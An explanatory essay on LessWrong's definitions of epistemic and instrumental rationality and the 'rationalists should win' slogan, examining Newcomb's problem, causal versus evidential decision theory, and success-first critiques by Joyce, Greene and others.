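# LessWrong's idea of rationality as winning and its influence on AI safety research

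## What did LessWrong mean by epistemic and instrumental rationality?

LessWrong is a web forum on human rationality and artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded it in early March 2009. The people who gathered around the forum and a handful of related blogs became known as the rationalist community, which is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. They adopted Yudkowsky's idea that being rational means both believing what is true and achieving what one values, along with his informal word for the second, "winning". Some of them went on to work on the dangers of advanced AI and brought this ideal to that work.

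The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that started with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. It opened in November 2006, according to the LessWrong entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Yudkowsky wrote for the blog almost daily for two years, according to *Rationality*, a reader's online abridgement of his essays, and then moved the essays to LessWrong as its first content. Readers call them the Sequences because he arranged them in thematic series to be read in order. They were published as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015.

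The book's publisher was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. MIRI predates both blogs, and Yudkowsky came to human rationality from AI. Much of MIRI's work is on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Alignment is one part of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI. The people around LessWrong have cared most about loss of control over advanced systems and about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential.

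### The two definitions

Yudkowsky defined both terms in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, posted on 16 March 2009, when the forum was a few weeks old. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". To explain accuracy, he compares beliefs to a map and reality to the territory. If a person's mental model of a room contains a bookcase that isn't there, she will be disappointed when she goes to fetch a book. Instrumental rationality concerns steering, or choosing actions that lead to outcomes one prefers. He sometimes calls this winning, but adds that he doesn't mean winning at other people's expense, since a person's values cover everything she cares about, including other people.

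The word "systematically" is important in both definitions. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and becomes rich has achieved something she values, but her way of choosing loses money nearly every time. Whether she was rational depends on how well her method works across the cases in which a person might use it.

The text now online differs slightly from the 2009 text. The wiki page by Bensinger and Elo, *Map and Territory (Sequence)*, describes the opening part of the book as an edited and expanded version of the blog posts. The book's version of the essay, *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, has the same two formulas word for word as the online text, so their exact phrasing may well be later than the original post.

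### The mathematics behind them

Yudkowsky ties each kind of rationality to a branch of mathematics that experimental psychologists use to decide whether human judgements are correct. Probability theory is the standard for belief. In his example, which psychologists have recorded in experiments, a person rates "Bill plays jazz" as less probable than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". This cannot be right, because every accountant who plays jazz is a jazz player. In symbols, P(A) ≥ P(A,B), where P(A,B) is the probability that A and B are both true.

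The inequality holds because the probability of both A and B equals P(A) multiplied by the probability of B given A, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that Bill plays jazz, and a 90% chance that he is an accountant if he does. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, and it could not exceed 5% however well accountancy suited Bill. The added detail makes the description more lifelike but less probable, so people who judge probability by how lifelike a description seems rank the two wrongly.

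For action the standard is decision theory, and in particular the rule of maximising expected utility. Take each possible outcome of an act, multiply its value to the person choosing by its probability, and add up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose a stranded woman needs $50 for the last train home and must choose between two bets. Bet A pays $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Bet B pays $50 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. A pays more on average, $50 compared with $45. But getting home is nearly all she cares about tonight, so she gives $50 a value of 10, $100 a value of 12 and nothing a value of 0. The expected value to her is 0.5 × 12 = 6 for A and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B, so she should take B. Someone who didn't need the train fare could reasonably take A. Either choice is consistent with the theory, which takes people's values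 as given.

The same calculation shows how closely the two kinds of rationality are connected. If bet A wins 80% of the time, its expected utility is 9.6 and she should take it. If she wrongly believes the figure is 50%, she will pick the worse bet even though her arithmetic is correct. Yudkowsky uses the word "Bayesian" to cover both beliefs that fit a coherent set of probabilities and decisions that maximise expected utility.

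Yudkowsky then gives two reasons why none of this exhausts the subject. One is that nobody can do the calculations, any more than they could predict the stock market from the movements of quarks. A complete set of probabilities over thirty yes-or-no questions, allowing for every way the answers might depend on one another, requires more than a billion numbers (2³⁰ − 1), and ordinary life poses far more than thirty questions. He gives this as the reason the subject needs an entire forum and can't be covered by a short list of axioms. People have to rely on habits, remedies and some knowledge of the errors they are prone to.

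His other reason is that people dispute the rules themselves. Probability theory runs into trouble when the number of observers is uncertain, as does decision theory in cases like Newcomb's problem, where another agent may have predicted the choice in advance. In such cases, Yudkowsky falls back on the plain words "truth" and "winning". He says a scientist just beginning to study fire does better to point at a campfire than to define fire in terms of phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off. "Winning" likewise named what the formula of maximising expected utility was supposed to capture, which left room to conclude that the formula had failed.

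He also uses "rational" as a term of approval, so he thinks anyone who says that the instrumentally rational thing is X but the right thing is Y is using one of the words in some other sense. He suggests saying instead that running away would benefit oneself but that one hopes one would try to drag the child off the railway tracks. This works for a decent person, whose values already include concern for the child, but much less well for a monster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button to press. On Yudkowsky's definition, the madman who presses it is achieving his values, and the definition doesn't imply that he ought to have had different ones.

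### Where the distinction came from

Philosophers have long separated theoretical reason, which concerns what to believe, from practical reason, which concerns what to do. The idea that some practical reasoning concerns only means is just as old. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means. Kant wrote of hypothetical imperatives, commands that bind a person only if he wants the end they serve. Philosophers give Hume's name to the thesis that practical rationality consists entirely of fitting means to ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this thesis as still controversial, since it seems to leave people free to ignore morality whenever morality doesn't serve their ends.

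Yudkowsky's instrumental rationality differs somewhat from the philosophers' version. Much of the philosophical literature is about whether a person's attitudes cohere, in the sense that she intends the means she believes her end requires. The Encyclopedia describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle that, unknown to her, contains petrol. Her intentions are coherent, but she has failed by the standard of achieving her values. Whether she has failed systematically depends on how she usually checks bottles. The LessWrong definition is based on results, so assessing a person's actions involves her knowledge of the world in a way that assessing coherence alone does not.

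Philosophers who thought of epistemic rationality as the pursuit of a goal gave different accounts of that goal. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010), a conference paper, collects several of them. For Richard Foley, writing in 1987, the goal was to have true beliefs and no false ones right now. The restriction to the present rules out adopting a baseless belief today because it will lead to many true ones later, as a scientist might if a credulous patron would fund his laboratory in return. The paper also reports Vahid's proposal that the aim is to maximise truth and minimise falsity across a large body of beliefs over a long period. Yudkowsky's talk of systematically improving accuracy is closer to Vahid's view than to Foley's.

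The closest ideas in psychology are those of Jonathan Baron and Keith Stanovich. Baron, in his textbook *Thinking and Deciding*, judges thinking by how well it serves the thinker's goals, which is close to LessWrong's idea of winning. Stanovich, who studies why intelligent people reason badly, draws the same distinction between epistemic and instrumental rationality and uses the same terms.

The record only partly shows how much of this Yudkowsky borrowed. In the 2009 essay, he says that probability theory and decision theory are the psychologists' standards, but he doesn't name a source for the two terms. *The final book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of the last part of the Sequences book, points to Baron's textbook for a fuller account of normative rationality, but a reading recommendation in a later book is weak evidence of the 2009 post's sources. When EA Forum contributors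 drafted an encyclopedia entry on the subject, MichaelA, in *Instrumental vs. epistemic rationality*, wondered whether anyone outside LessWrong used the terms. Pablo replied that academic philosophers commonly do, and that LessWrong "probably took it" from them, which seems right but isn't certain.

Yudkowsky wrote about instrumental rationality before he adopted the academic term. In *Lost Purposes* he called it "pragmatic rationality" and linked it to decision theory rather than probability theory. He used the same phrase alongside "epistemic" rationality in *Purpose and Pragmatism* (2007). By March 2009 he had replaced "pragmatic" with "instrumental".

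Other people soon treated the pair as settled science. *Confusion over two kinds of rationality* (2012), a post on the blog Rationally Speaking, ascribed the two-part definition to philosophy and cognitive science and blamed many muddled arguments on people forgetting it. The blog post *Rationalities One and Many* (2013) complained that the Less Wrong crowd assumed the division to be exhaustive with "astounding dogmatism", and at times came close to plagiarising reference books in cognitive science. It asked why checking one's beliefs and getting what one wants should be the only rational activities. That is a fair question to put to the forum, but less so to Yudkowsky, who says in his own essay that some questions about how to think, such as how to feel about the truth once one has it, fall outside both theories.

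### Is seeking truth only a way of winning?

If winning is the aim, why should anyone care about truth except as a means? Yudkowsky (2006) took up this question in *Why Truth?*, published in the first month of Overcoming Bias, more than two years before LessWrong existed. The older version, titled *Why Truth? And…*, gives three motives for wanting the truth: curiosity, usefulness and morality. Each leads a person to different questions. A curious person pursues whatever puzzle appeals to her, and may prefer a hard one because it is more fun. Someone who thinks truth-seeking is a duty pursues the truths that are important to his ideals, and is likely to think that other people should be looking too.

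A person who wants truth for its usefulness ranks questions by how much the answers would improve her decisions. Without further information, the stranded traveller's best choice has an expected utility of 9. If she could learn in advance whether bet A will win, she would take A in the half of cases where it does and B in the rest, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 9 = 10.5 (assuming the bets are independent). Knowing the answer would therefore raise her expected utility by 1.5. By this measure, a fact that couldn't change her choice has no value, even if she is very curious about it.

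Yudkowsky valued usefulness mainly because it provides an external check on reasoning. If an aeroplane falls out of the sky, the designer's thinking about aerodynamics was flawed. Curiosity provides no such check, and he remarked that campfire tales of gods and heroes satisfied it for a very long time. He was wary of morality as a motive because a duty to be rational easily turns into a code of manners, and people who reach the wrong answer then protest that they behaved properly. His example was Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who quotes the odds of survival to four significant digits and is wildly wrong nearly every time.

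The version of *Why Truth?* now on LessWrong opens with the claim that the goal of instrumental rationality mostly speaks for itself, and ends with Yudkowsky calling curiosity the most foundational of the three motives for seeking truth. Neither passage is in the older text, so the current version is poor evidence of what he was saying in 2006. The older text still makes clear that he considered usefulness only one of several reasons to seek truth.

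Philosophers have argued over a stronger thesis, the instrumentalist conception of epistemic rationality. On this view, believing rationally just is taking good means to the end of true belief. W. V. Quine expressed the idea when he called the theory of how we ought to reason "the technology of truth-seeking" (quoted in Brössel, Eder and Huber 2013, *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*). The view is attractive because it explains why a person ought to believe what the evidence supports. Doing so is a means to true belief, just as finding a bridge is a means to crossing a river.

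In a 2003 paper, Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, argued against the view that epistemic rationality is instrumental. He calls the view "ultimately indefensible" in the abstract on his *Online Papers* page. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, sets out his reasoning. If epistemic rationality is instrumental, evidence gives a person a reason to believe something only if the belief would serve one of his goals. Yet people treat evidence as binding on everyone, whatever their goals. An instrumentalist can explain this by saying that practically everyone wants the truth, but Kelly answers that practically nobody wants it about everything. He has no wish to know whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child, and he wants not to know the ending of a film he plans to see. If a stranger on the bus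 describes the last scene in convincing detail, Kelly still has excellent reason to believe that the film ends that way. He has this reason even though the belief serves none of his goals, so the reason can't depend on them.

The film is the best of his examples, but the instrumentalist can answer that Kelly may want the truth about the ending and want the surprise more. This answer doesn't work for Humphrey's siblings, where Kelly has no competing desire. The instrumentalist might also say that truths about trivial matters help us reach truths we care about. Sometimes they do, but Kelly insists that some never will. Another answer is that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who forms a belief takes on that aim. Kelly replies that a heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that a person has the goal of owning a heart that pumps blood.

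The instrumentalist's one remaining option is to stop asking what people actually want. We can judge anyone's beliefs by how well they would serve the goal of truth, whether or not the person has that goal, much as we can judge a stranger's chess moves without supposing that he is trying to win. Kelly answers that this abandons instrumentalism, because what is instrumentally rational for someone depends on the goals he actually holds. He seems to be right, since a standard that applies to people who don't care about its goal is no longer advice about getting what they want. According to the handout, a philosopher might happily accept this, dropping the comparison with means and ends while keeping the idea that truth is the point of forming beliefs.

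Stephen Grimm, whose work the same handout covers, proposed instead that we judge one another's beliefs by how well they serve everyone's practical goals, since any piece of information might be useful to somebody. This explains why a careless belief about Humphrey is still open to criticism. But it also requires a general duty to preserve whatever might be useful to others, and the handout raises the question of whether that duty would forbid crumpling a piece of paper that someone else might want smooth.

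The more recent *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (Cowie, 2014) starts from the fact that believing in line with one's evidence is generally useful. Cowie argues that if epistemic reasons have nothing to do with usefulness, it is an awkward coincidence that the two agree so well. Kelly's side can respond that evidence points towards truth and true beliefs tend to be useful, so the agreement has an ordinary explanation. Cowie considers the responses open to his opponents and finds them inadequate. But he would need to show that the usefulness of evidence creates the reason to follow it, and the film-goer on the bus still seems to have an epistemic reason they have no use for.

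Kelly still gives goals a place in inquiry. He calls good theoretical reasoning a "hybrid virtue" because it requires sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons. A natural division is to use our goals to choose which questions to investigate and how long to spend on them, and to use the evidence to answer them. *Why Truth? And…* fits this division fairly well, since its three motives set priorities among questions but don't justify any particular answer.

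Yudkowsky had written in *Purpose and Pragmatism* that usefulness is among the best signs of truth, but that saying it is truth would be like saying that driving to the supermarket is eating chocolate. One can agree that truth and usefulness are different and still hold that usefulness is the only good reason to want truth. The 2009 definitions leave this question open because they list two kinds of rationality without ranking them, and his readers answered it in opposite ways. In a 2013 discussion of the 2009 essay, *[SEQ RERUN] What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, one reader called it "intellectual masturbation" to obtain accurate beliefs and then do nothing with them. Anyone who agrees will find it hard to fault a false belief that helps its owner, and may seriously consider deliberate self-deception.

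People inside the community have raised a further objection to basing beliefs on winning alone. To work out which beliefs will help one win, one must already have some beliefs about how the world will respond. Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue in a post on the EA Forum that "winning" therefore offers very little guidance about what to believe. Depending on how one interprets the word, it either allows a very wide range of beliefs or relies on unstated assumptions that it cannot justify. They turn to principles that do not appeal to success, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

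## Where did "rationalists should win" come from, and does the argument hold?

The slogan comes from an argument about a puzzle in decision theory. In January 2008, more than a year before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky posted *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on Overcoming Bias. "Rational agents should WIN," he wrote, and soon he was saying "rationalists" instead of "rational agents". He was objecting to philosophers who considered a choice in the puzzle rational even though it predictably leaves people poorer.

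### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In Yudkowsky's version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only box B. Its predictions have been right in all 100 previous games.

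By the time she chooses, box B is already full or already empty. These are her possible payoffs:

| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Omega predicts both kinds of people with 99% accuracy, the figure Yudkowsky used when he retold the story in 2009. Those who take only box B find it full 99% of the time, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Those who take both boxes find B full only when Omega is wrong, so they average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

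The puzzle works even if Omega is far from perfect. If its accuracy is p, taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss, and any higher accuracy gives taking only B the better average. A friend who knew the player well could probably predict the choice more accurately than that.

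### The case for taking both boxes

Taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off in either column of the table. She gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Nothing she does now can change whether box B is full. Philosophers call this a dominance argument. A friend who could see into box B and wanted her to be rich would tell her to take both, whatever he saw.

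The rule of maximising expected utility doesn't settle which option she should take, because it depends on the probability of each outcome given the act, and there are two ways of working this out. Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence. If she takes only B, that is a sign that Omega predicted it, so the chance that B is full is 99%, which gives the averages above. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Her choice can't fill or empty the box, so the probability that B is full is some number q whichever option she takes. Taking only B is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. If q is one half, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000.

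Yudkowsky called taking both boxes the dominant consensus in decision theory. Among philosophers more widely, it was more popular than taking one box but well short of a majority. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one and 47% gave some other answer.

People who take one box have a standard retort: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers answer that Omega has chosen to reward irrational dispositions, and that once the boxes are on the ground it is too late to do anything about it.

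### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from a point his opponents accept. Under causal decision theory, a person who can commit herself to taking only box B before Omega examines her should do so, because the commitment causes Omega to fill the box. Yudkowsky worked on self-modifying AI, and he concluded that an AI that followed causal decision theory and expected to meet Omega would rewrite itself to take only box B.

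This isn't enough to show that the theory is wrong. If Omega paid a million dollars to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, the belief might be worth acquiring, but Paris would still be in France. Yudkowsky has to show that Omega isn't just bribing people to be irrational.

He does so by asking what the reward depends on. A being could reward people born with a certain gene, whatever they choose. It could also reward only people who choose by a particular procedure, such as listing their options in English and taking the last one in alphabetical order. Omega instead pays anyone it expects to take only box B, whether they reach that choice by careful mathematics or by superstition. So someone who loses the million can't complain that Omega discriminated against her way of thinking, since she was free to use any that led her to take only box B.

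He argues that a rational person should therefore never envy someone else's mere choices, since she could have made the same choices herself. She may still envy another person's genes or cheerful temperament, which she can't choose.

The last step is to drop any method that predictably does worse because of the choices it recommends. Philosophers usually decide which choice is reasonable and then ask whether reasonable people end up with the money. Yudkowsky wants to start with the people who leave with the most money, work out what kind of agent tends to do so, and revise the idea of reasonableness to fit. His opponents object that taking one box makes sense only if the chooser holds the absurd belief that her choice can affect a box Omega has already filled or left empty. He replies that she can take one box without believing this.

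He applied the same test to his own methods. He thought people would have to abandon Bayesian reasoning if it ever earned systematically lower rewards than some alternative purely because of the decisions it produced. He accepted that one can't define rationality both as whatever wins and as probability theory plus decision theory. But he claimed that, as far as anyone knew, the laws of winning had turned out to be those two theories.

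The money in the puzzle stands for whatever a person values, which may be other people's happiness or how things go a million years from now.

He raises the stakes by imagining a woman whose daughter has a disease that kills 90% of its victims. Box A contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may contain one with a 95% chance. He asks whether the mother would still insist on doing the reasonable thing, or would wish with all her might that taking only box B were reasonable. The example makes losing hurt more on both sides of the argument. If box B is already empty, a mother who takes only B has left behind the one serum that could have saved her child.

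The essay also applies this idea to a stranger case. Vann McGee had argued that an infinite series of bets can guarantee a loss (a "Dutch book") for anyone whose utility function has no upper limit, and that our utilities must therefore have one. Yudkowsky disagreed. He would rather have an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years than an 80.0001% chance of living any finite number of years, however large, which implies that his utility function is unbounded. If a rule of reasoning required him to change what he wanted, he would throw out the rule, since changing his values instead would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1 million so that his decision theory looked good. He seems right that people shouldn't pick their values to suit a theory. But McGee's argument is about losing, so by his own standard Yudkowsky needed a better way of choosing,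 which he said he still had to figure out.

He admitted that none of this was a decisive criticism of causal decision theory. For that, he would have needed to publish a worked-out alternative, and he later wrote up a theory under which an agent takes one box.

### Rachel's reply

The best answer to the argument comes from a 1999 book by James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky quotes it at length. In Joyce's version of the puzzle, a rich psychologist who is very good at predicting people's choices offers Rachel a $1,000 bill on Monday, on her way to the bank. The Friday before, he put $1 million in her account if he thought she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he thought she would accept it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, praises this version for making it so clear that refusing the bill puts no money in the account.

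Rachel takes the bill and has $1,000. Her friend Irene refuses hers and has $1 million. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel says yes, because the psychologist would then have made her rich. But Rachel is wishing for Irene's options. Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Each could gain $1,000 by taking the bill, so Rachel can envy Irene's options and still think Irene should have taken it.

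Yudkowsky responds that Irene had better options only because of her predicted choice, so Rachel really envies Irene's choice. He advises, "Just do the act you envy." But this advice doesn't help Rachel on Monday. If her account is empty and she refuses the bill, she goes home with nothing. She would have done better if, on Friday, she had been the kind of person the psychologist expected to refuse. Yudkowsky comes close to saying this himself when he writes that Rachel wishes she had a disposition to choose differently.

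Irene can reply that the disposition brings no benefit if it gives way when the time comes to choose, because a good psychologist would have foreseen that too. Anyone who wants to be the refusing type must therefore be prepared to refuse. This is correct, but Rachel can accept it. She thinks the disposition is worth having and that acting on it costs $1,000, and these beliefs are consistent.

### Judging acts or judging methods

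Greene traces the disagreement between the two sides to the choice of what to vary. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical researcher, who has to make that choice before giving a treatment and measuring its effect.

Suppose we vary the act. We take people whose bank accounts the psychologist has already dealt with, and have some accept the bill and others refuse it. Controlling for what was already in their accounts, accepting makes people $1,000 richer. Now suppose we vary the decision theory people use, and then let the psychologist make his predictions. People whose theory implies they should refuse tend to get $1 million, while those whose theory implies they should accept tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure cause and effect, so one can favour taking one box and still think that decisions should be based on causes. Greene considers it a distraction to frame the problem,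 as is usual, as a dispute over how to define expected utility.

Joyce and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about what makes a choice rational. For Joyce, it is the act with the best effects in the situation the person is actually in, while for Yudkowsky it is whatever act the best method of choosing would recommend. Yudkowsky's argument works if we judge methods, but Rachel's reply works if we judge acts. Neither side can refute the other just by pointing to the money, because they disagree about which sum is relevant.

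Greene's reason for judging methods rather than acts is that false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, and it would be odd if her rationality were one more obstacle. If we remove the other differences between people, the rational ones should do best. The argument is attractive, but it is less a proof than an account of what one might want "rational" to mean. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that people are sometimes punished for good choices, as an honest person is under a corrupt government. Greene does take away one excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that it rewards people whom it expects to take one box, so anyone who judges acts should accept that rational people do worse here.

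He uses "success-first" for theories that judge methods by their results, and such theories long predate Yudkowsky's essay. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. Real people mostly say heads. If 80% of them do, two strangers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Schelling concluded that players need some rule to beat chance, and that the best available rule is rational, whatever its justification. David Gauthier in 1986, Edward McClennen in 1990 and Christopher Meacham in 2010 proposed theories of choice in a similar spirit.

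A success-first theory needs a fairness condition. Without one, a decision theory would be judged worse if a demon killed everyone who used it. Greene's condition is that rewards and punishments must not depend essentially on which decision theory a person uses. He compares ignoring this condition to giving up on a flu treatment because the patients who received it, and only they, were poisoned. The condition is a more exact version of Yudkowsky's point about the alphabet. In 2009, a LessWrong reader raised a puzzle in which Omega fills box B if and only if the player is irrational. If rationality is whatever wins, then any strategy that gets the million is rational, so the box should have been empty. Greene's condition excludes such cases.

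The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows what the approach commits people to. In this version, the player can see into both boxes before she chooses. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what they contain. Followers of these theories therefore tend to find box B empty, while followers of a theory that recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the million is visible tend to find box B full. If we judge methods by their results, we have to say that it is rational to see $1,001,000, know for certain that it is all there, and take only $1,000,000. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius has called people who accept this "insane". This conclusion is much harder to believe than the one about closed boxes, but it rests on the same premise.

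In the other case, which involves no predictor, Susan would enjoy smoking and believes that it is correlated with lung cancer only because a hidden condition tends to cause both. On a simple reading of evidential decision theory she should abstain, since smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. Greene thinks that she should smoke, because neither her choice nor her method of choosing affects whether she has the condition. Abstaining would lose her a pleasure without preventing cancer. Paying attention to success therefore requires checking that people's way of choosing is what made them healthy or rich, not just copying what they do.

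Judging acts one by one can also lead to disaster without a predictor. Greene cites a case called Satan's Apple, from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She likes apple, but if she eats infinitely many slices, God will expel her from the garden. One more slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off eating it. If she chooses the better act every time, she eats them all and is expelled.

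Greene examines existing candidates for a decision theory that produces success and finds none entirely satisfactory. McClennen's agents keep their resolutions, which helps only if they knew about the prediction in time to make one. Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence about the world, so they don't need to have made a resolution. But without evidence, they don't know whether the prediction has already happened. Planning to take one box gains $999,000 if it hasn't and loses $1,000 if it has. One-boxing is therefore the better plan only if the chance that the prediction is still to come exceeds 1 in 1,000, and it is hard to see how someone without any evidence could estimate that chance.

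Greene's own test is also limited, because a player's decision theory can't have influenced a prediction made before she was born. In that case, he says, an experiment that seemed to compare decision theories would really be comparing something else, such as ways of producing people. Yudkowsky wanted to win in all such cases, and it isn't clear that Greene's defence covers them all.

### Whose money counts?

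Defenders of causal decision theory have also tried to connect it with getting rich. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2021) presents the debate as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. In the abstract of an earlier version, Erica argues that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. Chloe objects that this unfairly compares people who had different opportunities. She concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they end up with. On the causalist's view, the one-boxer did not create the million in Box B, because it was there before she chose, while the two-boxer added $1,000 to what she would otherwise have had.

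This is a reasonable way to answer "why ain'cha rich?", but it requires Chloe to adopt a new version of causal theory. An opponent can also say that Erica's habit of taking one box created her million, which brings them back to arguing about whether to credit acts or habits.

Decades earlier, philosophers on both sides had noticed that the argument kept ending in deadlock. David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, called it a standoff in 1981, and Terence Horgan, who opposed causal decision theory, called it a stalemate in 1985. Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, have a similar complaint about their own community, where they often hear that one can choose between decision theories by picking the one that gets the most utility. Everyone can agree to avoid a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another, they say, but this rules out very little. Beyond that, the judgement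 that a theory "wins" in a thought experiment often amounts to an intuition about what one should do in it. The intuition may be a good one, but then the case for the theory rests on that intuition rather than on how much money the theory earns.

### From "should win" to "systematized winning"

What counts as success is less obvious outside thought experiments. Nozick's original player has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but she could be wrong, so even the claim that one-boxers get richer assumes that her confidence is justified. Greene handles this by imagining versions of each problem in which the player's probabilities match the real chances. Real people can't arrange that, and they usually face a situation only once, so their results also depend on luck.

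LessWrong's readers misunderstood "Rationalists should win" as soon as it became popular. In April 2009, a month after the forum opened, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop saying it, because people took it as a promise that anyone who called herself a rationalist would get whatever she wanted without effort and despite any disadvantage. He had meant it for people who keep losing and console themselves with how reasonable they have been. If supposedly irrational people systematically and predictably outcompete someone, he argued, she should reconsider what she calls rational. He suggested some replacements and asked readers for better ones. The one that lasted became the title of a LessWrong Wiki entry, *Rationality is systematized winning*. According to the entry, it isn't rational to cling to a way of thinking, however cherished, that systematically gives poorer results than some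 alternative.

In the discussion that followed, several readers pointed out that a rational agent maximises expected success, given what she knows, and may still fail. One reader gave the example of a bet on two dice that pays $100 if they add up to less than 5, costs $10 if they add up to more than 5, and otherwise pays nothing. Of the 36 possible rolls, 6 win and 26 lose, so the bet is worth about $9.44 on average and someone who hasn't seen the dice should take it. Another person has glimpsed a six on one of them and knows that the bet will lose. The first person will accept the bet and lose $10 without having made a mistake.

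Other people in the discussion worried that this lets people excuse their failures. Managers of failed trading companies have said that their strategy was excellent and that the market did something it shouldn't have done once in the lifetime of the universe. Usually the better explanation is that their expectations were wrong. And if the goal were a high expectation, anyone could reach it by buying a lottery ticket and convincing herself that it would win. A rational person wants the prize itself and uses her expectations to choose how to pursue it. Expected success is a sensible standard only for someone whose beliefs are well founded.

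Luck also makes the most successful people poor guides to which method is best. Suppose 1,000 people each put $1,000 into savings and have $1,050 a year later, while another 1,000 each spend $1,000 on a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $500,000. The gamblers finish with an average of $500, less than half of what the savers have. Yet there is a 63% chance that at least one gambler wins, and then the richest of the 2,000 people will be a gambler. To find the better method, we have to compare the results of everyone who used each one. Yudkowsky's advice to look at the agents who leave with the most money works in Newcomb's problem because Omega's predictions are so reliable, but applied carelessly where luck matters more, it would favor the gamblers' method.

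Some environments are unfair in ways that don't average out. One reader proposed that rationalists should expect to win when things are fair, or when they are unfair at random over a long period, but not when the unfairness always runs against them. Another raised the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver has an advantage if others believe she is reckless, because they will swerve. The reader added that if everyone's beliefs about her are held fixed, she can only gain by being more rational. This is true, but those beliefs depend partly on what she is like. The oncoming driver is predicting her behaviour, as Omega does but less reliably, so the question of whether to judge acts or methods comes up again.

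The LessWrong post *Whining-Based Communities* describes people who respond to unfairness by congratulating themselves on their reasonableness and blaming an unreasonable society for holding them back. It argues that a rational strategy adapts to how others behave and doesn't depend on their being rational. If someone chooses a plan that would work only with perfectly rational colleagues, knowing she has none, then the plan is a bad one and their irrationality doesn't excuse its failure.

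People tended to shorten even the longer phrase. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, another post from the community, calls "rationality is winning" "a bit of a trap". The slogan was aimed at people who performed rituals of logic without noticing that these got in the way of their goals, and at critics who took such people as proof that rationality doesn't work, and it was a useful correction for both. Readers who complained that rationalists didn't seem more successful than anyone else were holding the community to a much stronger claim.

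On 26 December 2023, Yudkowsky tried again to clarify the slogan, offering two sentences in its place. He wrote that he would have used more technical words if he had thought sooner about how people online take phrases out of context. In the first sentence, he called a person's current success "a sanity check" on how much rationality she can claim. This makes success an upper limit on the claim, so someone who is doing badly should be modest about her methods. Success doesn't prove that a person's methods are good, since she may only have been lucky.

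As a strict limit this is too strong, since the person who accepted the dice bet lost through no fault of her own. It works better as evidence that builds up. Suppose a woman says that her way of making decisions succeeds 80% of the time. We learn little from one failure, because that would happen one time in five anyway. If the method succeeds in three or fewer of ten independent attempts, then either she is wrong about it or an event with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance has happened. A person's present circumstances often result from a few large decisions and a good deal she didn't choose, so for most people the check is fairly weak.

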